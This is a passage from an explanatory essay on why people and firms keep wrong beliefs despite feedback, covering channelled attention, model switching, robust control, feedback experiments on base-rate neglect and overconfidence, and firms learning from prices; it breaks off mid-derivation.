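People can also become overconfident by chance. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers who had the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated what they would sell without advertising and underestimated the return to advertising, like the overconfident worker. The other 44% made the opposite mistakes.

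### Learners who value information

The learner described so far chooses whatever looks best today. A more patient learner would sometimes accept a lower payoff to learn something useful for later. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* shows that, under similar conditions, she still fails to learn the truth whenever she gives the next period less weight than the present one.

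The reason is that experiments become less valuable as she learns, while the payoff she gives up to run them stays the same. In the worker's case, moving her effort a distance D from what looks best lowers her payoff that period by D²/2 and adds about D² to V. The average loss from not knowing the slope is 1/(2V) per period, so the extra precision reduces it by about D²/(2V²). If she gives each period's payoff δ times the weight of the previous period's, the experiment is worthwhile only while V² is less than about δ/(1 − δ). With a δ of 0.99, deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile when V is about 10, and her belief about the slope then still has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Bigger experiments don't help, because the immediate loss and the later benefit both grow in proportion to D².

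So a policy with a positive chance of fully learning the truth in these settings is never optimal for such a person. Only someone who cares about her average payoff over an unlimited future can experiment enough to learn the truth without lowering that average, because the losses become negligible when spread over so many periods.

The paper also simulates forward-looking advertisers whose true slope is 1. Those who started with an estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and those who started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. Their discount factor δ was only 0.6, which is very impatient unless the periods are long. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how far off a patient firm's estimate would remain.

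### Variation from outside

Kaji and colleagues note that data from other sources, compulsory experiments or competitors' actions could change their conclusion. Suppose an employer again sets a worker's effort at 1 and 3 equally often, but this time she is uncertain about both the intercept and the slope. Her output averages 2 at the lower effort and 6 at the higher, a difference of 4 over two units of effort, so she learns the correct slope of 2. She gains about one unit of precision per period, so after 100 periods her belief about the slope has a standard deviation of at most about 0.1. The dogmatic worker's slope estimate stays at 1.7 however long the same schedule lasts.

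The same test would distinguish between two car dealers who both offer $2,000. Suppose each has to offer $2,000 to half of the owners and $6,000 to the other half. An open-minded dealer would find that the cars she buys are worth $4,000 on average at the low price and $6,000 at the high one, and would learn that higher offers attract better cars. A dealer who is certain that quality is unrelated to the owners' valuations would pool all her purchases and conclude that cars are worth $5,500 on average. Once she could choose her own price again, she would at first offer $2,750, close to the best offer of $3,000. But as cars bought at her own prices came to make up most of her records, her offer would move back towards $2,000.

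## What makes a person notice that a model is wrong

The car dealer who had to offer both $2,000 and $6,000 did not learn from her records that higher offers attract better cars, because she was certain that price and quality were unrelated. A real dealer might change her mind after seeing the figures, since few people are so certain about used cars that no evidence could persuade them otherwise.

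Economists who take this objection seriously have asked what would make her notice that her model is wrong. She might never compare the cheap cars with the expensive ones. She might compare them but keep her model until she finds a much better one. Or she might keep it but trust it less.

### Recording only what seems useful

If price and quality were unrelated, the dealer would have no reason to sort her purchases by price. A single running average would be enough, and it would not reveal the pattern. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues build a general theory on this idea, which they call channelled attention. They assume that a person attends to information if her model implies that it could improve her decisions, and they mostly study people who ignore everything else. In their theory, attention takes almost no effort. People can also see how the options they rejected would have turned out and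 look up anything that happened in the past, so a lack of data cannot explain the errors that persist.

To define a stable error, let nₜ be everything a person has noticed by time t, let π be her model and let π* be the correct one. The test uses the ratio

P(nₜ | π) / P(nₜ | π*).

The error is unstable if this ratio has a positive chance of falling arbitrarily close to zero over time, because what she has noticed would then make the truth look overwhelmingly more likely than her model. The error is stable if some way of paying attention that she considers sufficient prevents this. If she noticed everything, she would discover any error that the data could reveal. But she sees no reason to doubt her model and does not collect data to test it, so she can discover the error only through data she collected for other purposes.

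A patient who takes a cold medicine and keeps no record of her untreated colds can greatly overestimate how well the medicine works. Suppose that 80% of colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but she is sure that only 5% do so without it. She correctly learns from her treated colds that 80% clear up quickly, and she concludes that the medicine raises her chances of a quick recovery by 75 percentage points, when it does nothing.

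A person may overlook even an event she considers impossible, because according to her model she gains nothing by distinguishing it from other events. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment in which many experienced radiologists, searching lung scans for cancer, missed the image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. They concede that people can't ignore some events outside their models, such as a mushroom cloud on the horizon. But a single striking event seldom refutes a model. The evidence against most errors is in how often events occur, and people have to count events to notice it.

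### Being wrong and certain

Some errors can persist whatever a person's goals are, but she will notice others if she has the right goals. The table gives examples of both for a person who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision.

| Error | Example | Stable whatever her goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about false values | She is sure how well each treatment works | Yes |
| Leaving out outcomes that occur | She thinks no untreated cold clears up quickly | Yes |
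| Ignoring something that predicts outcomes | She thinks antibiotics work equally well on all bacteria | Yes |
| Uncertainty between wrong probabilities | She thinks either 1/8 or 1/4 of untreated colds clear up quickly, when half do | No |
| Expecting outcomes that never occur | She wonders how often an oil will make her ten years younger | No |
| Relying on useless predictors | She wonders how much better the oil works for some people than for others | No |

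When people are wrong but uncertain, the data they collect to resolve their uncertainty can show that every possibility they considered is wrong. A larger error can therefore be harder to discover than a smaller one. For example, an employee who thinks she always submits her travel receipts on time never checks, while one who admits that she sometimes forgets will put the task on a list and may be shocked to find it still there a year later.

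The size of the loss from an error doesn't affect whether a person notices it. She decides what to notice based on the value her model assigns to information, not its true value. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that every error is both stable and harmful in some decision problem, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Steven Levitt's study of a bagel seller provides a real example. The seller, an economist by training, baked sensible quantities but persistently charged the wrong prices. The accounts would have shown a mistake about how many bagels would sell at the current price, but the seller would have had to look for a mistake about sales at other prices. Levitt found the pricing error in the seller's own data.

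### Colleagues who copy each other

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues apply a 2018 version of the theory to correlation neglect. In their example, a new employee chooses each day between two actions, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time. Her first adviser is right 60% of the time. Her second adviser knows the answer for certain 30% of the time and otherwise repeats the first adviser's advice, so he is right 72% of the time.

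If both advisers recommend B, the second is probably repeating the first, and A is still slightly more likely to be right, at 52%. The employee believes their advice is independent, so she gives B a probability of 62% and chooses it. If the first recommends A and the second recommends B, the second must know the answer, so B is certainly right. But she gives B a probability of only 42% and chooses A.

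If she learns the right answer every evening, she only needs to tally each adviser's successes. Their success rates settle at 60% and 72%, which her model allows, so she never discovers the copying. Now suppose she learns the right answer only on some days. On the other days, she can still learn about the advisers from how often they agree, since two good advisers should agree more often than two poor ones. Independent advisers with these success rates would agree 54% of the time, but hers agree 88% of the time, which is inconsistent with her model. She discovers her mistake because getting less feedback gives her a reason to track how often they agree.

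This result depends on how the advisers copy. In the 2023 version, the second adviser always repeats the first, so their tallies are identical. Two independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time would have about a 6% chance of equal tallies after 100 days, and about 0.6% after 10,000 days. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that, in this version, the error survives full feedback only if she is already certain how good at least one adviser is, and so has no need to keep his tally. Without feedback, it survives only if she is certain how good both are, or certain that one of them is useless.

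The forecaster who wrote down the error of each of her four sources is in much the same position as the employee with full feedback. She needs only a running average of a source's squared errors to estimate its accuracy. Squaring removes the signs, so she cannot tell from these averages that the four errors tend to have the same sign.

### Meals, mornings and the gym

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues only briefly mention people projecting their current tastes onto their future ones. One of their examples is a man who thinks he is always in the mood for a morning run, so he need not notice the mornings when he would rather run later. But their test also applies to the diner who is certain that being full lowers the value of a meal by 3, when it actually lowers it by 6. She has no reason to compare the meals she eats when full with those she eats when hungry, so her error is stable.

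Her error would not be stable if she were unsure whether fullness takes off 2 or 3 and the answer affected what she bought. She would then have to make the comparison, and would find a difference of 6. Someone else might also notice the error first. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues argue that people notice errors in others that they miss in themselves, because they know less about others and so watch them more closely. A husband who shops for her and does not know how hunger affects her appetite would have to find out.

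They work through a related error about one's future self in more detail. Suppose a visit to the gym has a later benefit worth $10, and the effort it takes is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $20. A woman considering a 30-day membership expects to go whenever the effort costs less than $10, which is half the time. But on each day she values the later benefit at only $5, so she goes a quarter of the time. The membership is worth about $56, but she thinks it is worth $75 and buys it for $60. Each morning she only needs to ask whether she feels like going, not whether she is busy or just lazy. She would discover her error if she were unsure how often she would be tempted to stay at home and had to work out exactly what a membership was worth to her, for instance to choose among several.

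### What the seaweed farmers did not measure

The best field evidence for this kind of inattention comes from a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers, though it concerns neither projection bias nor correlation neglect. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied farmers who have to decide, among other things, how large to make the pieces of seaweed they plant, which they call pods. J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia* gives the sample as 232 farmers in Bali. The farmers saw the results of their choices at every harvest, and many had long experience.

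The survey found that the farmers paid no attention to pod size. The 2012 working paper, also called *Learning Through Noticing*, reports that farmers did not know the value of some of their own inputs, and that these were the inputs they failed to optimise. Trials suggested that pod size was particularly far from its best level.

The farmers did not change their behaviour when they had access to the data from the trials. They changed it only after Hanna and colleagues gave them summaries that pointed out the relationships they had been ignoring.

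Channelled attention predicts this for a person who ignores something that affects her results. A farmer who thinks pod size is irrelevant has no more reason to look for it in a table of trial results than in her own harvests. But the summaries also saved the farmers the work of analysing the data, and they came from outside experts whose advice a farmer might follow without checking. It is harder for either of these explanations to account for the evidence that farmers didn't know their own inputs.

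### Waiting for a better model

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a person who looks at all her data and has a rival model in mind. She uses one model at a time, updating her beliefs within it by Bayes' rule and acting on them. She also keeps track of the Bayes factor, which is

P(data | rival model) / P(data | current model).

Each of these probabilities is an average over the hypotheses in the model, weighted by prior probability. She switches models when the Bayes factor passes a fixed threshold, and may later switch back. A full Bayesian would instead give each model a probability and average their predictions. Ba considers such averaging unrealistic for world views that contradict each other, such as an earth-centred and a sun-centred astronomy.

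Under this rule, a forecaster who recorded every source's error would soon give up her belief in independence. If the errors are normally distributed, a model with the right correlation gains about 0.58 in log likelihood over hers each week. The Bayes factor passes 1,000 after about 12 weeks and a million after about 24, so even a very reluctant forecaster would change her mind fairly soon. The diner who eats equally often hungry and full would take longer. If her enjoyment varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3, the Bayes factor for the correct model passes 1,000 after about 55 meals.

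But the other forecaster, who recorded only the error of the four-source average, would have no reason to switch, because her model predicts those errors exactly. The same is true of the diner who eats the meal only when full. Ba proves that a model can persist against every rival, including the correct one, only if it can lead to a steady state in which its predictions about what the person sees are exactly right, and learning has a positive chance of staying there.

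Ba shows that a model needs the same long-run accuracy to survive against slightly different rivals as against very different ones, because a small change towards the truth is enough to improve any model that keeps making errors. However, a poorly fitting model can last if the person considers only rivals of a particular form, such as other straight lines when demand is curved.

A person might abandon a wrong model even if it would fit exactly in the long run, because she might switch before reaching the steady state. Suppose the model assigns prior probability w to the hypotheses that predict correctly in the steady state. If she takes the steady-state action throughout, the model assigns the data at least w times the probability that the truth does. A rival model that puts all its prior on the truth can therefore reach a Bayes factor of at most 1/w. Ba's condition for the model to persist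 against every rival is that w exceed 1 divided by the Bayes factor at which she switches. If she switches at 10, the model must put more than 10% of its prior on these hypotheses.

A simple wrong model can meet this condition when the correct model does not. The overconfident worker's predictions are exactly right once she settles on an effort of 1.5. Suppose she considers only two possible returns to effort and gives half of her prior to the one she will settle on. A colleague is unsure of both her own ability and the return to effort, and spreads her prior evenly over 40 combinations. If only one combination predicts correctly at the effort the colleague would choose, it has a weight of 2.5%, too little for a threshold of 10. A run of chance results could lead her to adopt the overconfident model. She would then choose an effort of 1.5, where that model's predictions are exactly right,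 so she would have no reason to switch back.

A lower threshold therefore makes both wrong and correct models easier to abandon. In an application to effort, Ba finds that overconfidence can persist against any competing model, but that for a wide range of parameters underconfidence cannot. This contrast must depend on the setting, since the underconfident worker in the earlier linear example also came to predict her output correctly.

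Ba's other application is to political news, where people choose what to read and do not fully recognise how biased it is. A crude view with two extreme positions can outlast a correct but more complex view. Suppose an issue is finely balanced but a newspaper reports it as if one side were entirely right. A reader who trusts the paper finds that this extreme position predicts its reports perfectly. The position may have half of her prior if she allows only the two extremes, but only a ninth if she allows nine positions. With a threshold of 5, a model needs a weight of more than 20%, so only the two-position view passes. Ba shows that the extreme view can even replace the correct one, leaving people persistently polarised.

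### Hedging against one's own model

A person can also suspect that her model is wrong without having an alternative. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studies someone who has a prior over a set of hypotheses but fears that the truth is not among them. She therefore chooses actions that would do reasonably well even if they are all wrong. Her concern fades when her model explains past observations well.

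Economists often describe this kind of caution with a method called robust control. For a hypothesis θ, it values an action at

min over Q of { E_Q[payoff] + KL(Q‖Qθ) / λ }.

She considers every process Q that might produce the outcomes, but adds a penalty that grows with Q's KL divergence from her hypothesis. λ measures her concern that the hypothesis is wrong. As λ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff, and as λ grows without limit, she looks only at the worst outcome.

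Suppose the learner who became certain that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time can choose between $5.50 and a bet that pays $10 on heads. If she has no concern that her model is wrong, she values the bet at $6 and takes it, although it is worth $5. With some concern (a λ of 0.1), she values it at about $4.77 and correctly takes the $5.50. Her belief about the coin is still just as wrong, and caution helps her only because the error made the bet look too good. If she had become certain of 40% instead, and the alternative to the bet were $4.50, she would wrongly refuse the bet even with no concern, and more concern would make her value it even less.

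According to Lanzani, a person's long-run behaviour depends on how quickly unexplained evidence makes her dissatisfied with her model. She may end up maximising her expected payoff, using robust control with a lasting concern that her model is wrong, or guarding only against the worst case. A 2023 version of the paper adds that the outcome also depends on whether her model is wrong.

Her behaviour may also cycle. Suppose she sees the coin only when she bets on it. If a series of bets produces too few heads, she becomes cautious and takes the safe payment. If her concern fades during the uneventful periods that follow, she starts betting again. Lanzani characterises how often each action occurs in the long run and applies the theory to cycles in monetary policy.

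### Whether more data helps

The theories disagree about how more data would affect someone whose model keeps making wrong predictions. In Ba's theory, enough data will make her abandon her model if she has a better one in mind. In Lanzani's theory, the data affects how cautious she is, and she may alternate between caution and confidence forever without finding a better model.

With channelled attention, extra data of the same kind has no effect. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that giving a person a complete archive of the past never exposes a stable error. The archive can even keep the person from noticing one. A manager with an archive can check each day whether a worker has succeeded more than half the time, and notice nothing else. Without an archive, he has to remember the success rate itself to update it, and may notice that it is higher than he thought possible.

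People may be more likely to notice that a model is wrong when they have a new question to answer. A consultant who does not know whether demand is high or low has to study a firm's sales closely to find out. She may then discover that the firm is wrong about how customers respond to prices, even though she started with the same false belief and knew less than the firm did.

The seaweed experiment counts against the idea that data alone is enough to make people notice a wrong model, but it does not show that attention was the only obstacle. Ba's theory requires a rival model, and a farmer who had never thought that pod size might matter did not have one. The summaries both directed the farmers' attention to pod size and gave them a rival model. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell some farmers only that pod size might matter and ask others only to record it.

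## Experiments on whether feedback corrects biases

Laboratory experimenters can control what people know at the start and how they receive feedback, which nobody could do on the seaweed farms. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) used this control to study why a mistake can survive 200 rounds of clear feedback. Their main experiment tests the same mechanism on base-rate neglect rather than on correlation neglect or projection bias. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging evidence about it.

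### Two hundred rounds of feedback

In each round, a computer randomly drew one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 were failures. It then ran a test that gave the right result 80% of the time. Before seeing the result, participants stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive, and how likely if it was negative.

Among the 100 projects, the test is positive for 12 of the successes and 17 of the failures, so the chance of success is 41% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 80% and 20%, as if successes and failures were equally common.

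The participants were 128 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Half of them, the informed group, knew the share of successes and the reliability of the test, while the uninformed group knew neither. Everyone did the task 200 times with the same probabilities. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project was a success, and a list of all past rounds stayed on the screen. Their answers had no effect on this feedback, so they could not produce misleading data for themselves as the car dealer did. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $25.

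In the first round, 56% of the informed group answered exactly 80% and 20%, and only 5% gave the correct answers. The group's average belief after a positive test was 64%. It fell to 53% by round 100 and was 54% in round 200, so on average they still thought a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than fail. The uninformed group started at 60%, mostly by guessing, and ended at 46%, closer to the correct answer than the informed group.

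The difference came from the people who had started at 80% and 20%. In an earlier draft of the paper, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) report that these people ended at 61% on average after a positive test, while the rest of the informed group ended at 45%.

The feedback was strong enough to correct them. On average, each round of feedback raises the log odds of the correct pair of answers over the pair 80% and 20% by about 0.18. A Bayesian who considered only these two pairs and gave the correct one a prior of one in a million would reach even odds after about 77 rounds.

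### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues suspected that the informed participants were too confident in their first answers. They repeated the experiment with a new informed group and told people after the first round if their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. In other groups, they replaced the list of past rounds with a running summary of how often projects had succeeded after each test result. The table gives the average belief after a positive test in round 200. The correct answer was 41%.

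| Group | Average belief in round 200 |
|---|---|
| Informed | 54% |
| Informed, told that their first answers were wrong | 43% |
| Informed, with a running summary | 44% |
| Uninformed | 46% |
| Uninformed, with a running summary | 41% |

Among those who learned that they were wrong, people who had started at 80% and 20% did about as well as the others, ending at 45% compared with 41% for the others. Evidently, they had been able to learn from the feedback all along. The summary also contained no new facts, since participants could have counted the successes on their screens.

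In another pair of groups, participants could lock in their answers for all the remaining rounds at any point, though this did not let them go home sooner. Only half of the informed participants chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94% of the uninformed. Few participants had worked out the right answer, which would have made stopping early sensible. The twelve people in the informed group who kept to 80% and 20% throughout watched an average of 61 rounds before locking in. By then the evidence would typically favour the correct answers by more than 50,000 to one.

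To compare the effects of confidence and inattention, Esponda and colleagues use a simple learning model. Let p₀ be a person's initial belief about the chance of success after a positive test, and let η be the number of observations that this belief is worth to her. She then sees n positive tests, a share f of which belong to successes, but takes in only a fraction σ of them. Her new belief is

(ηp₀ + σnf) / (η + σn).

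They assume that people with a running summary take in everything, which lets them estimate η from those groups and then σ from the original ones. For positive tests, η is 4.2 and σ is 0.10 in the informed group, compared with 2.2 and 0.18 in the uninformed group. With the roughly 58 positive tests that 200 rounds produce, the formula gives final beliefs of 51% for the informed group and 45% for the uninformed. If the informed had been as attentive as the uninformed, they would have reached 48%, so inattention accounts for about half of the gap and confidence for the rest. These estimates average over very different people, but they suggest that the informed group's initial belief was far from dogmatic, since it carried the weight of only about four observations.

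### Learning the answer or learning the method

People who end up with the right number may only have copied the frequencies they saw. To test this, Esponda and colleagues showed both original groups summaries of many more rounds, which brought nearly everyone close to the correct answers. They then gave both groups a new problem and told them that 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% reliable. About 47% of the formerly uninformed group neglected the base rate, compared with 25% of the informed group, who had already used such figures and seen that their answers were wrong.

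Even so, the informed group's average belief after a negative test was 41%, when it should have been 77%. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) reports a related experiment with people who had learned from feedback to raise their estimates after good signals and lower them after bad ones. Only half of them still did so when the numbers changed.

Esponda and colleagues also tried a voting problem, in which a participant and a computer choose between a sure $6 and a gamble that has a 40% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble goes ahead only if both vote for it, and the computer votes for it only when it will pay. Voting for the gamble is safe, because the participant gets $10 when the gamble would win and $6 when it would lose. Many people overlook this and think they are choosing between safety and risk. Their mistake resembles the car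 dealer's, since she also ignored what another party's choice revealed about value.

Over 99 rounds, participants saw the earnings of people who had voted each way. By the end, 57% of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of those who had started without this information. Among people whose first vote was wrong, the figures were 43% and 70%.

The researchers then described the same options in deliberately convoluted terms. Informed participants became less confident in their first votes, and 70% of them voted correctly at the end, close to the 73% of uninformed participants who did. The convoluted description seems to have helped by keeping people from thinking they already understood the problem.

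### Overconfidence that people acquire along the way

The people in these experiments learned too little from feedback, but people can also draw wrong conclusions from it. *Learning with Misspecified Models* (Galindo, 2023) compared three possible causes of lasting overconfidence. People may hold on to a wrong initial belief. They may fall into a learning trap, a steady state like the overconfident worker's. Or they may interpret results in a biased way, crediting successes to ability and blaming failures on circumstances.

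In Galindo's experiment, 86 students at New York University took six short quizzes and guessed whether their score on each was low, medium or high. For each quiz, they then chose one of three gambles eleven times, and saw ten outcomes of the chosen gamble after each choice. The chance of success depended on the gamble, their actual score and a rate that could be low, medium or high. The best gamble was always the one that matched the rate. Participants had printed tables of all the probabilities, but they did not know their scores or the rate.

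The next table shows how a trap works for someone whose score is middling but who is certain that it is high.

| Gamble | True chance of success (middling score, medium rate) | Chance she would expect with a high score and a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a high rate | 50% | 25% |
| Matches a medium rate | 65% | 35% |
| Matches a low rate | 45% | 45% |

If she chooses the gamble that matches a low rate, it succeeds 45% of the time, exactly as she would expect if the rate were low. She therefore keeps choosing it and never finds out that another gamble would succeed 65% of the time.

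Few participants fell into this trap. Where a trap was possible, 43% found the right gamble and mostly kept choosing it, a higher share than where there was no trap. Only 22% of the rest ended up in the trap.

After unusually few successes, participants moved towards gambles suited to a lower rate, and they moved further than a simulated Bayesian would have. After unusually many successes, they hardly moved towards gambles suited to a higher one. People would react this way if they blamed the rate for failures and credited their own scores for successes. About a third of participants started with a correct belief about their score and ended up overestimating it, which someone dogmatic about the correct score could not do. Galindo finds that biased updating describes most participants better than dogmatism, switching between models or unbiased Bayesian learning.

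Galindo's biased learner raises the likelihood of the data under each explanation to a power that depends on how flattering the explanation is. After good news, the estimated powers are 0.4 for a high score, 0.7 for a middling one and 1.5 for a low one. Suppose a piece of good news is 50% likely whether her score is high or low, so it isn't evidence for either. She treats its likelihood as 0.5^0.4 = 0.76 if her score is high and 0.5^1.5 = 0.35 if it is low. If she started with even odds between the two scores, she would now think a high score about twice as likely as a low one.

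Vanity may not be the whole explanation. Other participants did the same task with a stranger's score, knowing only the stranger's gender and whether he or she was American, and they reacted to news in much the same way. Galindo suggests that some of them had underrated the stranger and overcorrected when the results were good.

### The Bayesian reply

These results count against a purely Bayesian account, but a Bayesian can reply, following Bohren and Hauser, that biased updating can be treated as correct updating from a wrong model of the signals. Suppose a participant puts the probability of a high score at 50%, then raises it to 68% after good news but lowers it only to 45% after bad news. For these posteriors to average to her prior, she must expect good news only about 22% of the time. She reacts strongly to good news because she thinks it is rare.

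The translation is awkward because it requires her to disbelieve the probability tables in front of her and to keep getting good news more often than she expected. If bad news never lowered her belief, no forecast could make her a Bayesian. Galindo recorded choices but not forecasts, so the data are not a direct test of the translation.

A defender of the Bayesian account could also question the measurements. Galindo inferred participants' beliefs about their scores from which probability table they opened before choosing a gamble. Participants earned nothing for opening the right table, and in the first round only 69% opened the one that matched their own guess. The simulated Bayesian also starts by assigning equal probability to all three scores, while a real participant might be fairly sure of her score and reasonably react differently to the same news.

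Dogmatism does not fit the results well even in an experiment that follows the theory of misguided learning more closely. In Galindo's account of *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, overconfident participants moved in the direction the theory predicts for a dogmatic learner but stopped short of the steady state it predicts.

### Feedback on overlapping evidence and changing tastes

Base-rate neglect may be easier to unlearn than correlation neglect or projection bias, because people can detect it by counting successes. In slides from 2022, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel listed correlation neglect among the well-documented biases and said that less was known about how such biases interact with feedback. Their survey of earlier feedback experiments, in the *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, covers neither projection bias nor correlation neglect in the sense of double counting.

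The survey does include two experiments on related errors. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich gave people 30 rounds of feedback in a problem much like the car dealer's. People relied too much on the most recent rounds, and a summary of their past results helped them choose better. Esponda and Vespa (2018) studied people who saw only a selected sample of outcomes, like the hiring manager in He's example. Most failed to account for the selection and were still choosing poorly in the long run.

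The main evidence on whether feedback corrects double counting itself comes from Enke and Zimmermann's asset markets, where ten rounds of trading brought no improvement. The mistake would have been hard to discover in that time. If the signals' errors are normally distributed, a trader who fully neglects the overlap guesses too high in about 73% of the rounds in which computer A's signal is above the messages, and too low in about 73% of those in which it is below. A trader who handles the overlap correctly errs in each direction half the time. Over ten rounds, the first trader would err in the direction of A's signal about seven times and the second about five, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference would be clearer over 200 rounds, at about 145 against 100. But the first trader would have to compare her errors with A's signal to see the pattern, because her errors average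 zero.

A longer experiment on correlation neglect could also compare informed and uninformed groups. One group would know how the messages overlap, and the other would see only the messages and the true values. If the uninformed group eventually did better, that would suggest that people who think they know how to use the messages stop learning from the results.

Projection onto one's own future tastes is harder to test this way because the outcome is a feeling, and a hungry shopper who is later disappointed can blame the meal. An experimenter could offer the same familiar snack every day, ask people when they are hungry how much they will want it after lunch, and then ask after lunch how much they want it. Some participants could see a running comparison of their predictions with their later answers. For projection of information, a judge who has seen a puzzle's answer could predict how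 many others will solve it and then learn how many did.

### How to recognise a dogmatic prior

A finite experiment can show that a prior is very small, but not that it is exactly zero. If someone paid attention to all 200 rounds of the project task, considered only the correct pair of answers and the pair 80% and 20%, and still preferred 80% and 20% at the end, then with typical results her prior on the correct pair must have been below about one in a quadrillion. In the original informed group, 13% of people answered 80% and 20% in both the first and the last round. They behaved as though their prior on the correct pair was zero, but people who were not paying attention could have given the same answers.

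The round in which people change their minds gives some information about how small their prior was. A Bayesian with a prior of one in a billion would reach even odds after about 115 rounds, compared with 77 for a prior of one in a million. But someone who follows Ba's rule and switches models when the Bayes factor passes a million would also change her mind after about 77 rounds. Galindo points out that someone with an extremely high switching threshold looks the same as someone dogmatic. Esponda and colleagues saw both gradual changes and sudden jumps, but they did not design their experiment to tell such learners apart.

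Beliefs alone cannot distinguish confidence from inattention either, because the speed of learning in the formula above depends only on the ratio of σ to η. Someone whose initial belief is worth 42 observations and who takes in every new observation will follow the same path as someone whose initial belief is worth 4.2 and who takes in a tenth of them. A running summary helps distinguish confidence from inattention because paying attention to it takes almost no effort. Of the informed participants who had one, 8% still answered 80% and 20% in both the first and the last round, although they had to type in the observed frequencies every 20 rounds. They are the best candidates for dogmatism in these experiments, but there were only about five of them, and some may have misunderstood the question.

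Slow learning can also be a sign of non-Bayesian updating, as with the conservative learner whom Bervoets and colleagues describe. Asking people for more than one belief helps distinguish this from Bayesian learning with a wrong model. Someone who accepts that 15% of projects succeed is not a Bayesian if she puts the chance of success at 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, because a Bayesian's two answers would average to 15% and both of hers are higher. A Bayesian who trusts the test's stated reliability would give those answers only if she thought half of all projects succeed. After 200 rounds of feedback, an experimenter could ask a participant who gives those answers how many of the next 100 projects will succeed. An answer of 50 would make a dogmatic prior a plausible explanation, while an answer of 15 would mean that her mistake lies in how she combines the base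 rate with the test.

Telling people that their answer was wrong poses a different problem for the theory. Someone who is certain of her answer and trusts the experimenter gives this message a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe after such an event. Yet most people who received the message went on to learn from the feedback, which could not have been predicted from a dogmatic prior.

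## What a firm learns from market prices under each bias

A firm that misjudges what its rival knows gets less informative feedback than participants in the feedback experiments, who saw whether a project had succeeded. The firm sees the market price, which depends on demand, both firms' output and chance, and has to work out how much each contributed. In *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices*, He and Libgober find that a wrong belief about the rival's information shifts a firm's output in opposite directions depending on whether the firm knows how strongly price responds to supply or has to learn this from prices. Their 2022 paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, gives the details of the model.

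### Two firms and one price

Every day the level of demand, ω, takes a new value from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Each of two firms sees a private signal, which equals demand plus an error, and then chooses its output. The price is

P = ω − r(q₁ + q₂)/2 + noise,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs and r is the amount by which the price falls when average output rises by one unit. (He and Libgober call r an elasticity, but it is a slope.) A firm that produces q earns qP − q²/2, where the second term is its cost. Since demand averages zero, prices and outputs are often negative. He and Libgober interpret these as days when the market pays firms to take the good away.

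Each firm's signal error combines a part that both firms share with a part of its own. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. It is not itself a correlation. The correlation between the two errors is

κ² / (κ² + (1 − κ)²),

which is 0.16 when κ is 0.3 and 0.69 when κ is 0.6. The errors have the same variance whatever κ is, which is why a firm with the wrong κ misjudges only its rival and not demand.

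Suppose that demand and the signal errors each have variance one. A firm with signal s then expects demand to be gs, where g is 0.5 because half of the variation in its signal comes from demand. It expects its rival's signal to be ψ(κ)s, where ψ(κ) = (1 + ρ)/2 and ρ is the correlation between the errors. ψ(κ) is 0.5 when κ is 0, 0.578 when κ is 0.3 and 0.846 when κ is 0.6. Even if the errors are uncorrelated, a firm should expect its rival's signal to partly resemble its own, since both describe the same demand.

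Suppose the true values are r = 1 and κ = 0.3. A firm that is certain κ is 0.6 has projection bias about its rival's information, and one that is certain κ is 0 has correlation neglect. Both know how the rival's output depends on its signal, but they don't see the rival's signal or output on any given day.

### The direct effect

Suppose the rival produces a fixed multiple of its signal, so that qⱼ = aⱼsⱼ. He and Libgober prove that the firm can then do no better than to follow a rule of the same kind, qᵢ = aᵢsᵢ. After a signal s, it expects the rival to produce aⱼψ(κ)s, and therefore expects an average price of

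gs − r(aᵢ + aⱼψ(κ))s/2.

Multiplying this by the firm's output and subtracting its cost gives its expected profit, which is highest when

aᵢ = (g − rψ(κ)aⱼ/2) / (1 + r).

A firm with a larger *a* responds more strongly to news about demand, which He and Libgober call being more aggressive. If both firms have correct beliefs, each plays *a* = 0.218.

Suppose one firm knows r but believes κ is 0.6, while its rival keeps playing 0.218. After a signal of 1, the firm expects the rival's signal to be about 0.85, but the average is 0.58. The firm thinks the rival has seen nearly the same good news and will also raise output, which would hold the price down, so it plays only 0.204. A firm that knows r but believes κ is 0 thinks the rival has seen less of the good news, so it plays 0.223.

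### The learning channel

A firm that does not know r has to estimate it from prices. Suppose both firms have played 0.218 for a long time and one of them is certain that κ is 0.6. When its signal is 1, it expects demand of 0.5 and a rival output of 0.185. With r equal to 1, its model implies an average price of 0.298. The rival actually produces 0.126 on average, and the price averages 0.328.

The true explanation is that the rival has produced less than the firm thinks, but the firm is certain of both κ and the rival's rule, so it cannot accept this. It concludes instead that output has less effect on price. Its estimate of r has to make the expected price match the actual average, so

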